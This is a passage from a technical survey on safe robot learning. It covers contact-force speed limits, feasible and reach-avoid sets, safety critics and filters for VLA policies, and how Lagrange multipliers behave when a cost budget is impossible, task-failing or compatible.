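Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, studied 80 people who built block towers while a robot drove among them in a space 3.5 metres square. They measured how much each party did to avoid a collision, with positive scores for moving out of the way and negative scores for moving further towards one. At the American site, the robot scored 0.03 and the people −0.04. At the French site, where the robot was much larger, it scored 0.18 and the people 0.02. Compared with a robot that ignored people, the two cooperative models lowered combined productivity, though participants felt less discomfort around one of them.

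A planner that expects too much cooperation makes the opposite error to the freezing robot. It underestimates the cost of success and may judge a budget compatible with the task when it is too small for the task to succeed. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, describes freezing as an ongoing challenge.

### Contact limits and cycle time

In factories, the time limit can cause a conflict that simple arithmetic reveals. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, limits how hard a robot may strike somebody working beside it. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot installations, adopted these contact limits unchanged, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). The standard does not apply to household robots (ISO, 2025), so it would not cover the cup robot.

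The force limits come largely from measurements of when pressure begins to hurt, which researchers took on 100 adults at 29 places on the body. To turn a force into a speed, the specification treats a collision as two masses that meet through a spring. The robot has an effective mass m_R and moves at speed v towards a body part with an effective mass m_H, and the tissue between them has a stiffness k. When the tissue is most compressed, it has absorbed an energy of ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H). A spring that pushes back with a force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two equal at the largest permitted force gives the highest permitted speed:

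v_max = F_max / √(μk)

Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, calculated this speed limit for a 23.9-kilogram robot arm that might hit a worker in the chest. Under the specification, the robot's effective mass is half the arm's mass, about 12 kilograms, and the chest counts as 40 kilograms, so μ is 9.2 kilograms. The permitted force on one square centimetre of chest is 240 newtons, and the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre. These values give a limit of 0.50 metres per second. The researchers ran the arm at 0.42 metres per second to be cautious, compared with 1 metre per second at full speed.

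Suppose this arm moves 6 metres for each part it handles and needs 2 more seconds to grip and release. A part takes 8 seconds at full speed and 14 seconds at 0.50 metres per second. If the production line needs a part every 13 seconds and a worker is always within reach, the arm cannot keep up on this path without breaking the limit. Several changes would be enough to fix this:

- A policy that shortens the path to 5.5 metres takes exactly 13 seconds.
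- A blunter tool that spreads the force over 1.1 square centimetres raises the speed limit to 0.55, and a part then takes 12.9 seconds.
- An arm with an effective mass of 9.4 kilograms has the same higher limit.

A robot could learn only the first of these. Learning might also help because the true effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact. Zanella and colleagues report that the specification's estimate, half the arm's mass, is often too cautious but in some postures is too low and therefore unsafe. If the robot calculated the effective mass accurately instead, it could choose postures in which it is allowed to move faster.

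If the worker is only sometimes nearby, the robot can move at full speed and stop before any contact. Svarny and colleagues calculated that this requires a minimum distance of 1.17 metres, most of which is the 0.85 metres a person can walk while the arm reacts and stops. If a sensor measures only the worker's distance from the robot's base, the minimum increases by the arm's reach of 0.8 metres. When the researchers used a camera to track individual body parts, the arm could slow down near a hand and stop only for the head. This gave the shortest task times of the five safety arrangements they compared.

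The choice of controller can matter even more. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated an arm repeating a pick-and-place movement near a person for 15,000 seconds, using the same recorded human movements for each controller. A conventional controller, which had to follow its path exactly and slow down whenever the person was too close, averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps. Another controller, which predicted how close the person would come during braking and could leave the path to avoid them, completed 994 laps. A factory that tested only the conventional controller might blame the separation rule for almost all of the lost output. But the faster controller strayed far from its path, which could cause collisions with fixed equipment, and a cost based only on distance to people would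 not count them.

### Definition of a genuine conflict

Since its 2025 revision, ISO 10218-2 has classed only particular applications as collaborative, not robots themselves. Conflicts between task and safety also need to be assessed for each application.

For a given task in given surroundings, a conflict is genuine only relative to a stated robot, sensors, time limit and cost rule. These four things determine which policies are available and what each one costs, and therefore the cost of success, c_succ(σ). A required success rate σ and a budget b are in genuine conflict if

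- some policy reaches σ when the budget is unlimited, and
- b is less than c_succ(σ).

The first condition excludes tasks that the robot could not do even if safety were ignored. The surroundings include the people in them and how readily those people move out of the way. The neural network is not one of the four because engineers can replace it, but if the robot's onboard computer can only run a small network, that limit counts as part of the robot.

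Adding a camera cannot raise c_succ(σ), because the robot can ignore the new images and act as before. Allowing more time cannot raise it either, as long as the robot can wait at no cost, and neither can counting fewer events as costs. A conflict that is genuine for a robot with two cameras is therefore also genuine with only one of them, but the reverse does not hold. When the cup robot has one fixed camera and a glass is hidden behind the jug, a 90% success rate has a cost of 0.45, which genuinely conflicts with a budget of 0.1. A second camera that shows where the glass is reduces this cost to zero and removes the conflict.

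## States from which a robot can still finish safely

The cost of success describes a task from its starting position, but whether the robot can finish within its budget can change as soon as it moves. The budget may allow the robot to fetch the cup when the arm is at rest, but not after the arm has gone in on the wrong side of the jug, where it has no room to turn. To find out when a task became impossible, engineers have to look at single states. A state includes everything that affects what can happen next, such as the positions and speeds of the robot and the objects around it. It can also include the remaining time and budget.

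### The feasible region

Yang and colleagues simulated a braking car that shows how to tell whether a collision is already unavoidable. They describe the car by its speed v and its distance from an obstacle, and let it brake at up to 10 metres per second squared. The only safety rule is not to hit the obstacle. Under full braking the car needs v²/20 metres to stop, so at 20 metres per second it needs 20 metres. With 30 metres left, it can stop in time. With 15 metres left, it has not hit anything yet, but it will reach the obstacle at 10 metres per second even under full braking.

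The feasible region is the set of states from which at least one policy can obey the safety rules forever. For the car, these are the states in which d is at least v²/20. States outside the region are called inevitable collision states, because the robot will hit something whatever it does.

Each policy also has its own feasible region, the set of states from which that policy stays safe. A policy that never brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so it would hit an obstacle 30 metres away that a better policy for the same car would avoid. Yang and colleagues prove that a policy's own region lies within the overall feasible region. In their tests, the learned policies' regions grew during training until they nearly filled it.

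A policy can also leave the feasible region because it doesn't plan far enough ahead. The same researchers tested a planner that brakes as gently as it can while avoiding a collision within a fixed number of steps, each a tenth of a second long. When it looked only a few steps ahead, it braked too late and crashed from states where the car could have stopped. When it looked ten steps ahead, it avoided crashing from almost every state in the feasible region at the speeds they tested. A faster car would need a longer look-ahead, since stopping from 20 metres per second takes two seconds, or 20 steps.

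### The reach-avoid set

Any robot that can stop without doing harm is in the feasible region, so a parked car is always in it. A robot can therefore stay in the region without ever doing its task, which is the same weakness that Slater's condition has. The reach-avoid set contains only the states from which some policy reaches the goal without a violation on the way.

Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel to a door at the end of a 20-metre corridor within 60 seconds. Its top speed is half a metre per second, so the trip takes at least 40 seconds. Halfway along, a ramp leads down to an empty storage bay. The robot can roll down the ramp, but its motors are too weak to climb back up.

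| State | Can stay safe for ever | Can still deliver safely |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 60 seconds left | yes | yes |
| Halfway along, 35 seconds left | yes | yes |
| At the start, 35 seconds left | yes | no |
| In the storage bay | yes | no |
| At full speed, too close to a wall to stop | no | no |

In this example, the reach-avoid set is smaller than the feasible region because it leaves out the storage bay and the late start. Both are safe dead ends, where the robot breaks no safety rule but has no safe way to finish. In general, the reach-avoid set lies inside the feasible region if the episode ends on arrival or the robot can stay safe afterwards.

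The reach-avoid set allows no cost. If the robot has a budget, engineers can instead calculate the lowest cost of reaching the goal from each state, which is known as a minimum-cost reach-avoid problem. The robot can still finish safely from a state if that cost is no more than its remaining budget. When outcomes are partly random, engineers also have to choose how likely the robot must be to reach the goal, just as they choose σ for the whole task.

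### Remaining budget on a small grid

Castellano and colleagues define k(s, a) as the budget a robot needs for action a in state s when the limit must hold in every episode. Their formula is easiest to follow on a small grid.

A robot crosses a playroom from left to right, moving one column at a time, either straight ahead or diagonally into a neighbouring row. Driving over a toy costs 1, and the pillar blocks its square. The robot starts at C1 and finishes when it reaches column 4.

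| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | free | free | free |
| B | | toy | pillar | toy |
| C | start | free | toy | toy |

The calculation runs backwards from the end:

- In column 4 the robot has finished, so it needs no more budget.
- From A3 it can go to A4 for free, so it needs 0. From C3 both ways on lead over a toy, so it needs 1.
- From B2 it can go to A3 and needs 0. From C2 the pillar leaves only C3, which costs 1 and needs 1 more, so it needs 2.
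- From the start, moving to B2 costs 1 and needs nothing after that, so k is 1. Moving to C2 is free but needs 2 afterwards, so k is 2.

With a limit of 1, the robot has to drive over the toy at B2 straight away. If it always chose the move with the least immediate damage, it would go to C2, where it has done no damage but can no longer finish within its limit. With a limit of 2, it could still finish from C2.

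Castellano and colleagues prove that a policy stays within its limit in every episode exactly when it never takes an action whose k is larger than the remaining budget. The policy must therefore track that budget. At B2, a robot that started with a limit of 1 has nothing left and must go to A3, while one that started with a limit of 3 has 2 left and may also go to C3. A policy based only on the robot's square would treat both the same.

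In their example, an agent earns a reward and takes 1 unit of damage each time it goes left, and the episode ends when it goes right. With a damage limit of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. A policy without memory has to go right at once and earn nothing, because any fixed chance of going left would sometimes produce a sixth unit of damage.

Since k allows for the worst outcome, a rare accident affects it as much as a common one. If the floor at C1 is slippery and the robot can slide to C2 when it aims for B2, k for that move rises from 1 to 2, even if it slides only once in a million attempts.

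The formula counts damage and does not check whether the robot succeeds. This makes no difference in the playroom, where every move takes the robot towards the end, and Castellano and colleagues assume that every policy eventually ends the episode. If the robot could wait at C1 without causing damage, waiting would have a k of 0, and k would no longer measure the damage from crossing the room. Engineers can fix this by including the remaining time in the state and counting an unfinished episode as more damage than the whole budget allows.

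### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A damage count stays at zero until the robot hits something, so it does not measure how close the robot came to a collision. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, uses a safety margin instead. The margin ℓ(s) is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it has broken a limit. For the car, it is the distance to the obstacle.

The method then calculates V(s), the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from state s onwards:

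V(s) = the smaller of ℓ(s) and the largest V(s′) that any action can lead to

For the car, V = d − v²/20. At 20 metres per second and 30 metres from the obstacle, V is 10, because the car can stop with 10 metres to spare. At the same speed and 15 metres away, V is −5, because the car needs 5 more metres to stop. The feasible region is the set of states where V is at least zero. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes the states where V is negative as those from which failure is inevitable under any policy.

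Unlike the sum of costs in a CMDP, this minimum depends only on the worst moment. Ten safe minutes after a collision do not raise V, and a long series of near misses does not lower V below the value set by the closest one.

The classical way to calculate V is to divide the states into a grid. With 100 values for each number that describes the state, the car needs 10,000 grid points. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds, which would take 10²⁸ points. Researchers therefore train a neural network, called a safety critic, to estimate the value. The critic takes a state and an action and estimates the smallest future margin, and training moves each estimate towards a target:

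(1 − γ) × ℓ(s) + γ × the smaller of ℓ(s) and the critic's best estimate for the next state

The factor γ (gamma) is slightly below 1, which in theory makes the repeated updates converge to a single answer. But an estimate from a neural network no longer guarantees safety.

Tabbara and colleagues use such a critic to filter a robot's actions as it works. The critic scores each action a VLA policy proposes. If the score is too low, the filter samples other actions and runs the passing action closest to the proposal. Users give the safety rule in words, and the same critic works for different rules. In pick-and-place, table-wiping and block-stacking tasks, the filter reduced violations and worked to some extent with rules absent from its training data. But a filter like this would let the delivery robot roll down the ramp, because the robot can stay safe in the storage bay for ever.

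### ShieldVLA

A safety critic can also guide training. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, improve the reward in states where the current policy can stay safe and reduce the danger everywhere else. For systems with finitely many states and no randomness, they prove that the policy's feasible region never shrinks between rounds. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, apply the same division to VLA policies.

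Their method needs a safety margin for each camera image. A vision-language model rates every image from 0 to 1 on five questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. The method multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, for a maximum total of 19. For example, an image that scores 0.6 for closeness (weight 5), 0.6 for heading (4), 0.3 for contact (5), 0 for hidden obstacles (2) and 0.3 for lack of room (3) has a total of 7.8. A simple statistical fit turns this total into a margin, using only a label for each episode that records whether anything unsafe happened. The margins are noisy. On images from just before contact, scores from an improved set of questions ranked an unsafe image as more dangerous than a safe one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

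The safety critic learns from these margins while the policy trains. At each moment in the training data, the critic scores the action the policy would now take, and a gate selects one of two updates. If the score is above a small threshold, the update uses only the task reward. If the score is at or below it, the update ignores the reward and moves the policy towards actions with higher safety scores.

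The cost budget remains, but it has a smaller role. It sets β (beta), the strength of the recovery updates:

β ← β + η(average cost − budget), kept between 0.5 and 15

The rule for β is nearly the same as the rule for the Lagrange multiplier λ, except that β has no effect at moments that the critic rates as safe. After training, the robot runs the policy without the critic or the vision-language model.

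Tayal and Nambi compared the result with SafeVLA, the Lagrangian method that Zhang and colleagues used for their home robots. They tested both in five simulated settings with 200 episodes each, and counted an episode as a success only if the robot finished the task safely.

| Setting | Safe success, SafeVLA | Safe success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car that can only steer | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
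| Small wheeled robot (TurtleBot) | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Home robot, navigation | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Home robot, fetching | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Robot arm, reaching past a cylinder | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

Safe success rose by 13 percentage points on average. The abstract gives an average cost reduction of 57%, but the five reductions in the table average 47%. Test costs exceeded the budget on both the TurtleBot task (6.90 against a budget of 3.0) and the arm task (3.50 against 2.0). The two TurtleBot figures are only roughly comparable, because test episodes could last four times as long as training episodes.

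To separate the effect of the gate from that of the critic, Tayal and Nambi kept the same critic on the TurtleBot task but used its score as an ordinary penalty in every state, with a weight that followed the same update rule. Safe success was 33% with the penalty and 54% with the gate, and the cost was 7.80 and 6.90 respectively. The gate's success rate varied by about 5 percentage points between training runs, so the 21-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The lower success with the penalty was avoidable, since the same robot did better at a lower cost with the gate. They ran this comparison on only one of the five tasks.

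The gate's threshold reintroduces a trade-off between cost and success. In the steering-only car, raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 reduced the cost from 0.82 to 0.08 but also lowered success from 46% to 41%. A higher threshold applies the recovery update to more moments, including some in which the car was safe.

The critic estimates whether the robot can stay safe, regardless of the task. A delivery robot in the storage bay would have a high score, so training there would use only the reward. This may still teach the policy to avoid the ramp, because the robot never earns the delivery reward after going down it. But the critic gives no warning at the top of the ramp, and a low success rate after training would not show whether the robot had ended up in safe dead ends.

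A low score does not prove that a state is hopeless either. On the three tasks with continuous movements, the critic's target is computed from the policy's own next action, not the safest one. A car whose policy brakes gently could therefore have a negative score 30 metres from the obstacle, even though full braking would save it. On the two home-robot tasks, the target uses the safest of the 20 possible actions.

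### Feasible-future decoding

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* considers task completion as well as safety when choosing actions. It leaves a trained VLA policy unchanged and reconsiders the policy's choice of action while the robot works. The central quantity is the feasible-future mass of an action. In its simplest form, this is the probability that the robot will finish the task within its safety budget if it takes the action now and the same policy chooses every later action. The full version also gives more weight to futures with a high reward and less to those with a high cost.

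An ideal rule multiplies the policy's own probability for each action by a factor for the immediate reward and cost and by the feasible-future mass, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The researchers illustrate it with four actions:

| Action | Policy's probability | Safe right now | Chance of finishing safely | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shortcut | 16/27 | no | 0 | 0 |
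| Safe dead end | 8/27 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Risky route | 2/27 | yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Reliable route | 1/27 | yes | 1 | 2/3 |

The policy gives the unsafe shortcut the highest probability. Checking only the next move removes the shortcut, but leaves the safe dead end with 8/11 of the remaining probability. Only the last step, which takes the future into account, makes the reliable route the most probable choice.

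The mass depends on the frozen policy. In the storage bay it is zero for every policy, because none can drive the robot up the ramp. If the robot has instead stopped against a chair, and its policy learned from recordings in which no robot ever reversed, the policy may give reversing a probability of zero. The mass is then also zero, even though a controller that backed up a metre would free the robot. A positive mass therefore shows that at least one policy sometimes finishes safely from that state, but a mass of zero does not rule out that another policy could.

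Calculating the mass exactly would mean following every possible future, so the practical version, VICS (viability-corrected sampling), uses a rule of thumb. It lets the policy's action through unless the action repeats a move that has just failed or caused a collision, ends the episode without good reason, or is forbidden by an explicit rule. In those cases, it compares the original action and the 12 most probable ones, using scores that combine the policy's preference, recent harm and a small term that favours turning or moving forward over repeating recent moves. The last term stands in for the future but does not estimate the mass. The method also uses costs and target distances supplied by the simulator, which a real robot would have to measure.

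The researchers tested the method on three tasks in Safety-CHORES, the simulated homes from Zhang and colleagues' work, using two policies for each task. One policy was trained only for the task, and the other was also trained under a cost budget. For comparison, they ran each policy alone and with a method that scores only the next move.

| Task and training | Success: policy alone | Next-move check | VICS | Cost: policy alone | Next-move check | VICS |
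|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, task only | 89.4% | 77.5% | 89.4% | 1.66 | 0.93 | 1.63 |
| Pick up, with budget | 92.5% | 85.0% | 93.1% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Find object, task only | 78.0% | 67.5% | 75.5% | 7.97 | 0.93 | 3.39 |
| Find object, with budget | 85.0% | 81.5% | 85.0% | 1.12 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Fetch, task only | 48.8% | 30.8% | 51.2% | 15.05 | 2.97 | 10.78 |
| Fetch, with budget | 57.0% | 36.6% | 55.8% | 3.47 | 1.74 | 3.01 |

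VICS reduced cost in all six settings, by 2% to 58%, and success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the policy alone. The next-move check had the lowest cost in every setting but lowered success by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points. Its episodes were also shorter, so some of its low cost came from stopping early.

In one episode, for example, the robot had to find an apple. The policy alone kept repeating forward moves that failed, and it ended without success at a cost of 23. With the next-move check, the robot gave up early at a cost of 3. With VICS, it made the same first 68 moves as the policy alone, then replaced some of the failed ones with turns and backward moves and reached the apple at a cost of 11. The scoring rules help explain the early stop. The next-move check penalises movement after recent harm, but most of this penalty does not apply to ending the episode, so giving up scores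 relatively better once the robot has run into things. VICS lets a replacement action end the episode only when the target is in view.

With a budget of 5, only the robot that gave up would have stayed within budget. The robot that reached the apple would have exceeded it, so none of the three episodes would count as a safe success. The VICS run shows that a robot could reach the apple in that scene at a cost of 11, but not whether a lower-cost route existed.

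The experiments give less support to the term that represents the future. Removing only that term from VICS changed cost and violations by amounts small enough to be chance in every setting. On the object-finding task with the task-only policy, success was 3 points higher without it. Most of VICS's benefit probably comes from not repeating failed moves.

They also tried using simulation to choose actions on the fetching task, with the policy trained under a budget. Once, early in each episode, they simulated four continuations of the current action and of up to two alternatives, and the robot took the action that most often finished at zero cost. Episodes that finished at zero cost rose from 48 to 52 out of 172, which could easily be chance. Four continuations are also too few to identify a dead end, because an action with a 10% chance of safe success would fail in all four about two times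 in three.

VICS can miss the move that leads into a dead end because it intervenes mainly after something has gone wrong. It would allow the delivery robot's turn onto the ramp because that move is new, has not failed and breaks no rule.

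## What training does when the budget is too tight

A safety critic rates one state at a time, but a problem with the budget develops over thousands of training updates. Engineers can track it through the cost and the Lagrange multiplier λ. These eventually behave differently depending on whether the budget is impossible to meet, can be met only by failing the task, or is compatible with the task, but early in training the three cases can look the same.

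### λ under an impossible budget

Suppose a walking robot has to cross rubble so rough that even the policy with the best balance falls in 30% of episodes. A fall costs 1 and ends the episode, so c_min is 0.3. The engineers set a budget of 0.1 and a step size η of 0.035, and λ starts at zero. Since the expected cost never drops below 0.3, each update adds at least 0.035 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.007 to λ on average. λ therefore reaches at least 7 after 1,000 updates and at least 70 after 10,000.

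Many implementations divide the combined score by 1 + λ, which keeps the updates at a similar size as λ grows. The task reward then has a weight of 1/(1 + λ), which is 12.5% when λ is 7 and about 1.4% when λ is 70. The policy keeps learning to balance but learns less and less about crossing the rubble. The robot ends up crossing badly and still falls three times as often as the budget allows.

In theory, a very large λ selects the best crossing policy among those that fall least. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) describes an earlier, similar result for a method that adds a squared penalty for exceeding a limit. When a convex problem has no solution, that method converges to a solution of the nearest problem that has one, which for this robot would mean a budget of 0.3. But training a neural network is not a convex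 problem, and once the reward has a weight of 1.4%, random variation in the measured cost can easily outweigh it.

### A compatible budget with a bad start

Now put the same robot on gravel, where a careful policy crosses successfully and falls in only 5% of episodes. The budget of 0.1 is compatible there. On both surfaces the untrained robot falls every time. If each update lowers the cost by 0.005 until the robot can improve no further, λ develops like this:

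| Updates | Cost on gravel | λ on gravel | Cost on rubble | λ on rubble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.75 | 1.36 | 0.75 | 1.36 |
| 140 | 0.30 | 2.71 | 0.30 | 2.71 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 0.30 | 5.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.43 | 0.30 | 8.73 |

The two runs are indistinguishable before update 140. On gravel, λ peaks at 2.85 around update 180, when the cost reaches the budget. It then falls by only 0.00175 per update, because the cost is just 0.05 below the budget, and after update 1,000 it is still about 800 updates from zero. While λ is falling, the robot is more cautious than the budget requires, and an engineer who tested it at update 500 might blame the budget for this caution. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes the same rapid build-up of λ when training starts from an unsafe policy under a tight limit.

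λ can also rise late in training under a budget that the robot is able to meet. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), researchers rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and charged it for leaving a narrower safe zone. Under Lagrangian training, it stayed roughly within its limit for about 350 iterations. Then it learned to run, and its cost shot up because λ was too low for the new behaviour.

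### A task-failing budget

If every kitchen is cramped, each successful fetch costs 5 and standing still costs nothing. With a budget of 2, λ rises by 3η in each update where the robot tries and falls by 2η in each update where it stands still. Over a long run the rises and falls have to balance. If the robot tries in a fraction p of updates, then 3p = 2(1 − p), so p is 0.4. This is also the highest success rate the budget allows, since 0.4 × 5 = 2.

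With η = 0.012, λ soon settles into a cycle of five updates:

| λ | Score of trying (1 − 5λ) | The robot | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.216 | −0.08 | stands still | 0.192 |
| 0.192 | 0.04 | tries | 0.228 |
| 0.228 | −0.14 | stands still | 0.204 |
| 0.204 | −0.02 | stands still | 0.180 |
| 0.180 | 0.10 | tries | 0.216 |

λ stays close to 0.2 and the average cost is exactly 2, so neither number suggests a problem. But no single policy in the cycle has a cost of 2. If training stops on one update, the engineers get a robot that always succeeds at a cost of 5, and if it stops on another, they get a robot that never moves. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, point out that some earlier proofs for this type of training guarantee the limit only for a mixture of policies, or on average over the training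 rounds. A real network changes more gradually than the robot in the table, so its probability of trying drifts up and down.

### How the robot stops trying for good

The cycle depends on the robot trying again as soon as λ is low enough, but reinforcement learning can only learn from what happens in the training episodes. While λ is above 0.2, every attempt scores worse than standing still, so training makes attempts rarer. If the probability of an attempt has fallen to 1 in 1,000 by the time λ drops below 0.2, and each update uses 100 episodes, about nine updates in ten contain no attempt. The cost is then zero, and λ falls to zero within nine or ten updates. A successful fetch would then earn its full reward with no penalty, but the robot hardly ever attempts one.

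Training ends with zero cost, zero success and λ at zero. A λ of zero normally means that the budget does not restrict the policy, and here too the policy is now scored on task reward alone. If a policy trained without a budget succeeds far more often, the robot has probably lost the task behaviour during training. This can also happen when the budget is compatible with the task.

A penalty that is too high from the start has a similar effect. *Constrained Policy Optimization* also trained the circling four-legged robot with fixed penalties. With a penalty of 1, the robot incurred huge costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. In simpler tasks, λ started at 1,000 and then adjusted during training, which kept the policy within its limit but could reduce its reward substantially.

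*SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues, 2026) reports a collapse in spacecraft docking that has a different cause. The researchers started with a method that has no λ and instead multiplies all later rewards by 1 − δ whenever the craft breaks a limit, with a larger δ for a worse violation. A speed limit of 0.05 metres per second applies within half a metre of the dock. A craft that hovers just outside this zone earns almost the full reward for being close and breaks no limit, while one that goes in risks losing part of its future reward. In a simplified model, the researchers calculated that with δ at 0.3, each moment in the dock would have to earn more than 40 times the reward for hovering to make docking worthwhile. Training therefore loses the goal because staying outside scores higher.

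The simulated satellite entered the docking corridor in 3.7% of episodes and never completed a docking. The researchers then added a second signal, worth 1 for every moment within the docking tolerances, and did not reduce it after violations. The satellite then completed 79.4% of its dockings, while its compliance with the limits fell from 97.1% to 94.5%. The entire drop came from a line-of-sight rule that the researchers treat as a soft limit. Most of the apparent conflict between docking and safety, which had shown up as hovering, was avoidable.

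### Signs that tell the cases apart

No single measurement identifies the kind of budget, but four together narrow it down.

| Sign | Impossible budget | Task-failing budget | Compatible budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ late in training | Keeps rising | Levels off or cycles, or drops to zero if the robot stops trying | Levels off or cycles, sometimes at zero |
| Cost after training on cost alone | Stays above b | Reaches b or less | Reaches b or less |
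| Successes in episodes that cost b or less | Some, by luck | Often none in the scenes that cause the conflict | Common if training works |
| Results by scene | Same scenes exceed b in every run | Same scenes fail in every run | Failures vary between runs |

A rising λ shows only that the current policy is over budget. If training on gravel got stuck at a cost of 0.3, λ would follow the same straight line as on rubble. Engineers can test whether the budget is feasible by removing the reward and training the robot only to reduce cost. If the cost falls below 0.1, the budget is feasible. If it stops at 0.3, the budget may be impossible, or training may have missed a better policy.

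Training on cost alone cannot show whether a budget is too tight for the task, because a robot that stands still stays within the budget either way. Engineers need to look at successful episodes. If the robot tries a variety of routes through a cramped kitchen over hundreds of attempts and never succeeds at a cost of 2 or less, a conflict is likely. A few low-cost successes don't prove that the task fits the budget, because some may be luck, like those of the cup robot that cannot see the hidden glass.

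Engineers should also look at each scene separately. If several training runs with different random starts all fail in the same 20 kitchens, the cause is probably in those kitchens or in something all the runs share, such as the camera. If the runs fail in different kitchens, at least one policy has succeeded in each kitchen, and engineers can check the safety cost of those successes.

Another option is to give the success rate its own limit and multiplier. Arora and colleagues mention an earlier method by Roy and colleagues that does this by setting a lower bound on the probability of success. In the cramped kitchens, the robot cannot meet both a required success rate of 90% and a budget of 2. The success multiplier rises because the robot succeeds too rarely, and λ rises because the robot's cost exceeds the budget. If both multipliers use the same step size, the robot ends up attempting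 the task in about 42% of episodes while both multipliers grow without bound. λ was steady under the task-failing budget before, but now it diverges as it would under an impossible budget.

### What a cap on λ hides

Many implementations cap λ. With a cap of 2, λ would reach it at about update 82 on both gravel and rubble. On gravel it would start to fall once the cost dropped below 0.1, but on rubble it would stay at 2 for the rest of training. A graph of λ on rubble would then look as if training had converged, and only the cost, still at 0.3, would show that it had not.

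A low cap on λ can also make a compatible budget look impossible. Pandit and colleagues' drone needs a λ of 6.04 to keep its average overshoot to 0.5 centimetres, so with a cap of 5 the best-scoring policy would exceed that budget. Similarly, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a problem with a fixed penalty on any excess over the limit has the same solution as the original problem if the penalty is at least as large as the ideal λ. An impossible budget has no such λ, and the size of the penalty only determines how much extra cost the policy incurs in return for reward.

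### A multiplier for every state

A single λ reacts to the average over all starting states, so it cannot show where the trouble is. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, trained a second neural network that gives each state its own multiplier, λ(s). For a state from which no policy can meet the limit, the cost is always too high, so every update raises λ(s) and it grows towards infinity. The researchers interpret the values as follows:

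| λ(s) | Position of the state |
|---|---|
| Zero | Inside the feasible region |
| Positive and finite | On its edge |
| Infinite | Outside it |

Their example is again a braking car, this time one that needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. With 30 metres left, λ(s) should be zero, and with 8 metres left it should grow for as long as training continues. Engineers could use the network to map the starting positions from which safety is impossible. No trained network outputs infinity, so the researchers set a threshold by rule of thumb and treat anything above it as infinite.

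Cordiano and colleagues use the same idea with one multiplier for each starting state. They limit the probability that a system ever leaves its safe region, and show that the starting states with a finite ideal multiplier are exactly those from which some policy can respect the limit. But how fast a multiplier diverges depends on the step sizes. Their theory requires steps that shrink over time, and a step of 1/k at update k satisfies its conditions. With those steps, if the limit is 5% and the best policy from some state fails 8% of the time, λ for that state is only about 0.22 after 1,000 updates and 0.43 after a million. λ grows without bound, but too slowly for a threshold of 10 to reveal in practice that the limit is infeasible. When they train a neural network, they sample λ only up to a chosen maximum, so there too a large finite value has to represent an infinite multiplier.

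The map can also be wrong in the other direction, because λ(s) rises in states the policy handles badly, even if a better policy would be safe there. Multiplier networks are also unstable to train. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by adding a squared penalty for violations, which takes effect before the multiplier has adjusted.

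These maps show where the robot cannot be safe, but they miss places where it can stay safe only by failing its task. The delivery robot in the storage bay would have a λ(s) of zero. In a cramped kitchen, λ(s) would be finite because the robot can always stand still. To map conflicts with the task, engineers would have to include success among the limits, as with the two multipliers in the kitchens.

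### What other methods do when they are over budget

Each update of constrained policy optimization searches the trust region, the set of policies close to the current one. Among the policies there that it predicts will meet the budget, it looks for the one with the highest reward. It does not adjust λ from one update to the next. If no policy in the trust region meets the budget, the method takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as the trust region allows. If one update can lower the walking robot's cost by at most 0.005, the method would spend about the first 180 updates on gravel in recovery and then start to improve the crossing. On rubble it would never leave recovery, so the task reward would never influence the policy. If recovery steps continue long after the cost has stopped falling, either the budget is impossible or the learner is stuck.

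Several later methods are designed to protect the reward during recovery. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the reward in the recovery step so that the new policy performs about as well as the old one. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) lowers the cost without losing reward where possible, and stays in recovery until the cost is below the budget by a margin. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits both the average cost and rare high costs, and brings the average back within its limit first. These changes make recovery less damaging on gravel, but on rubble there is still no policy that meets the budget.

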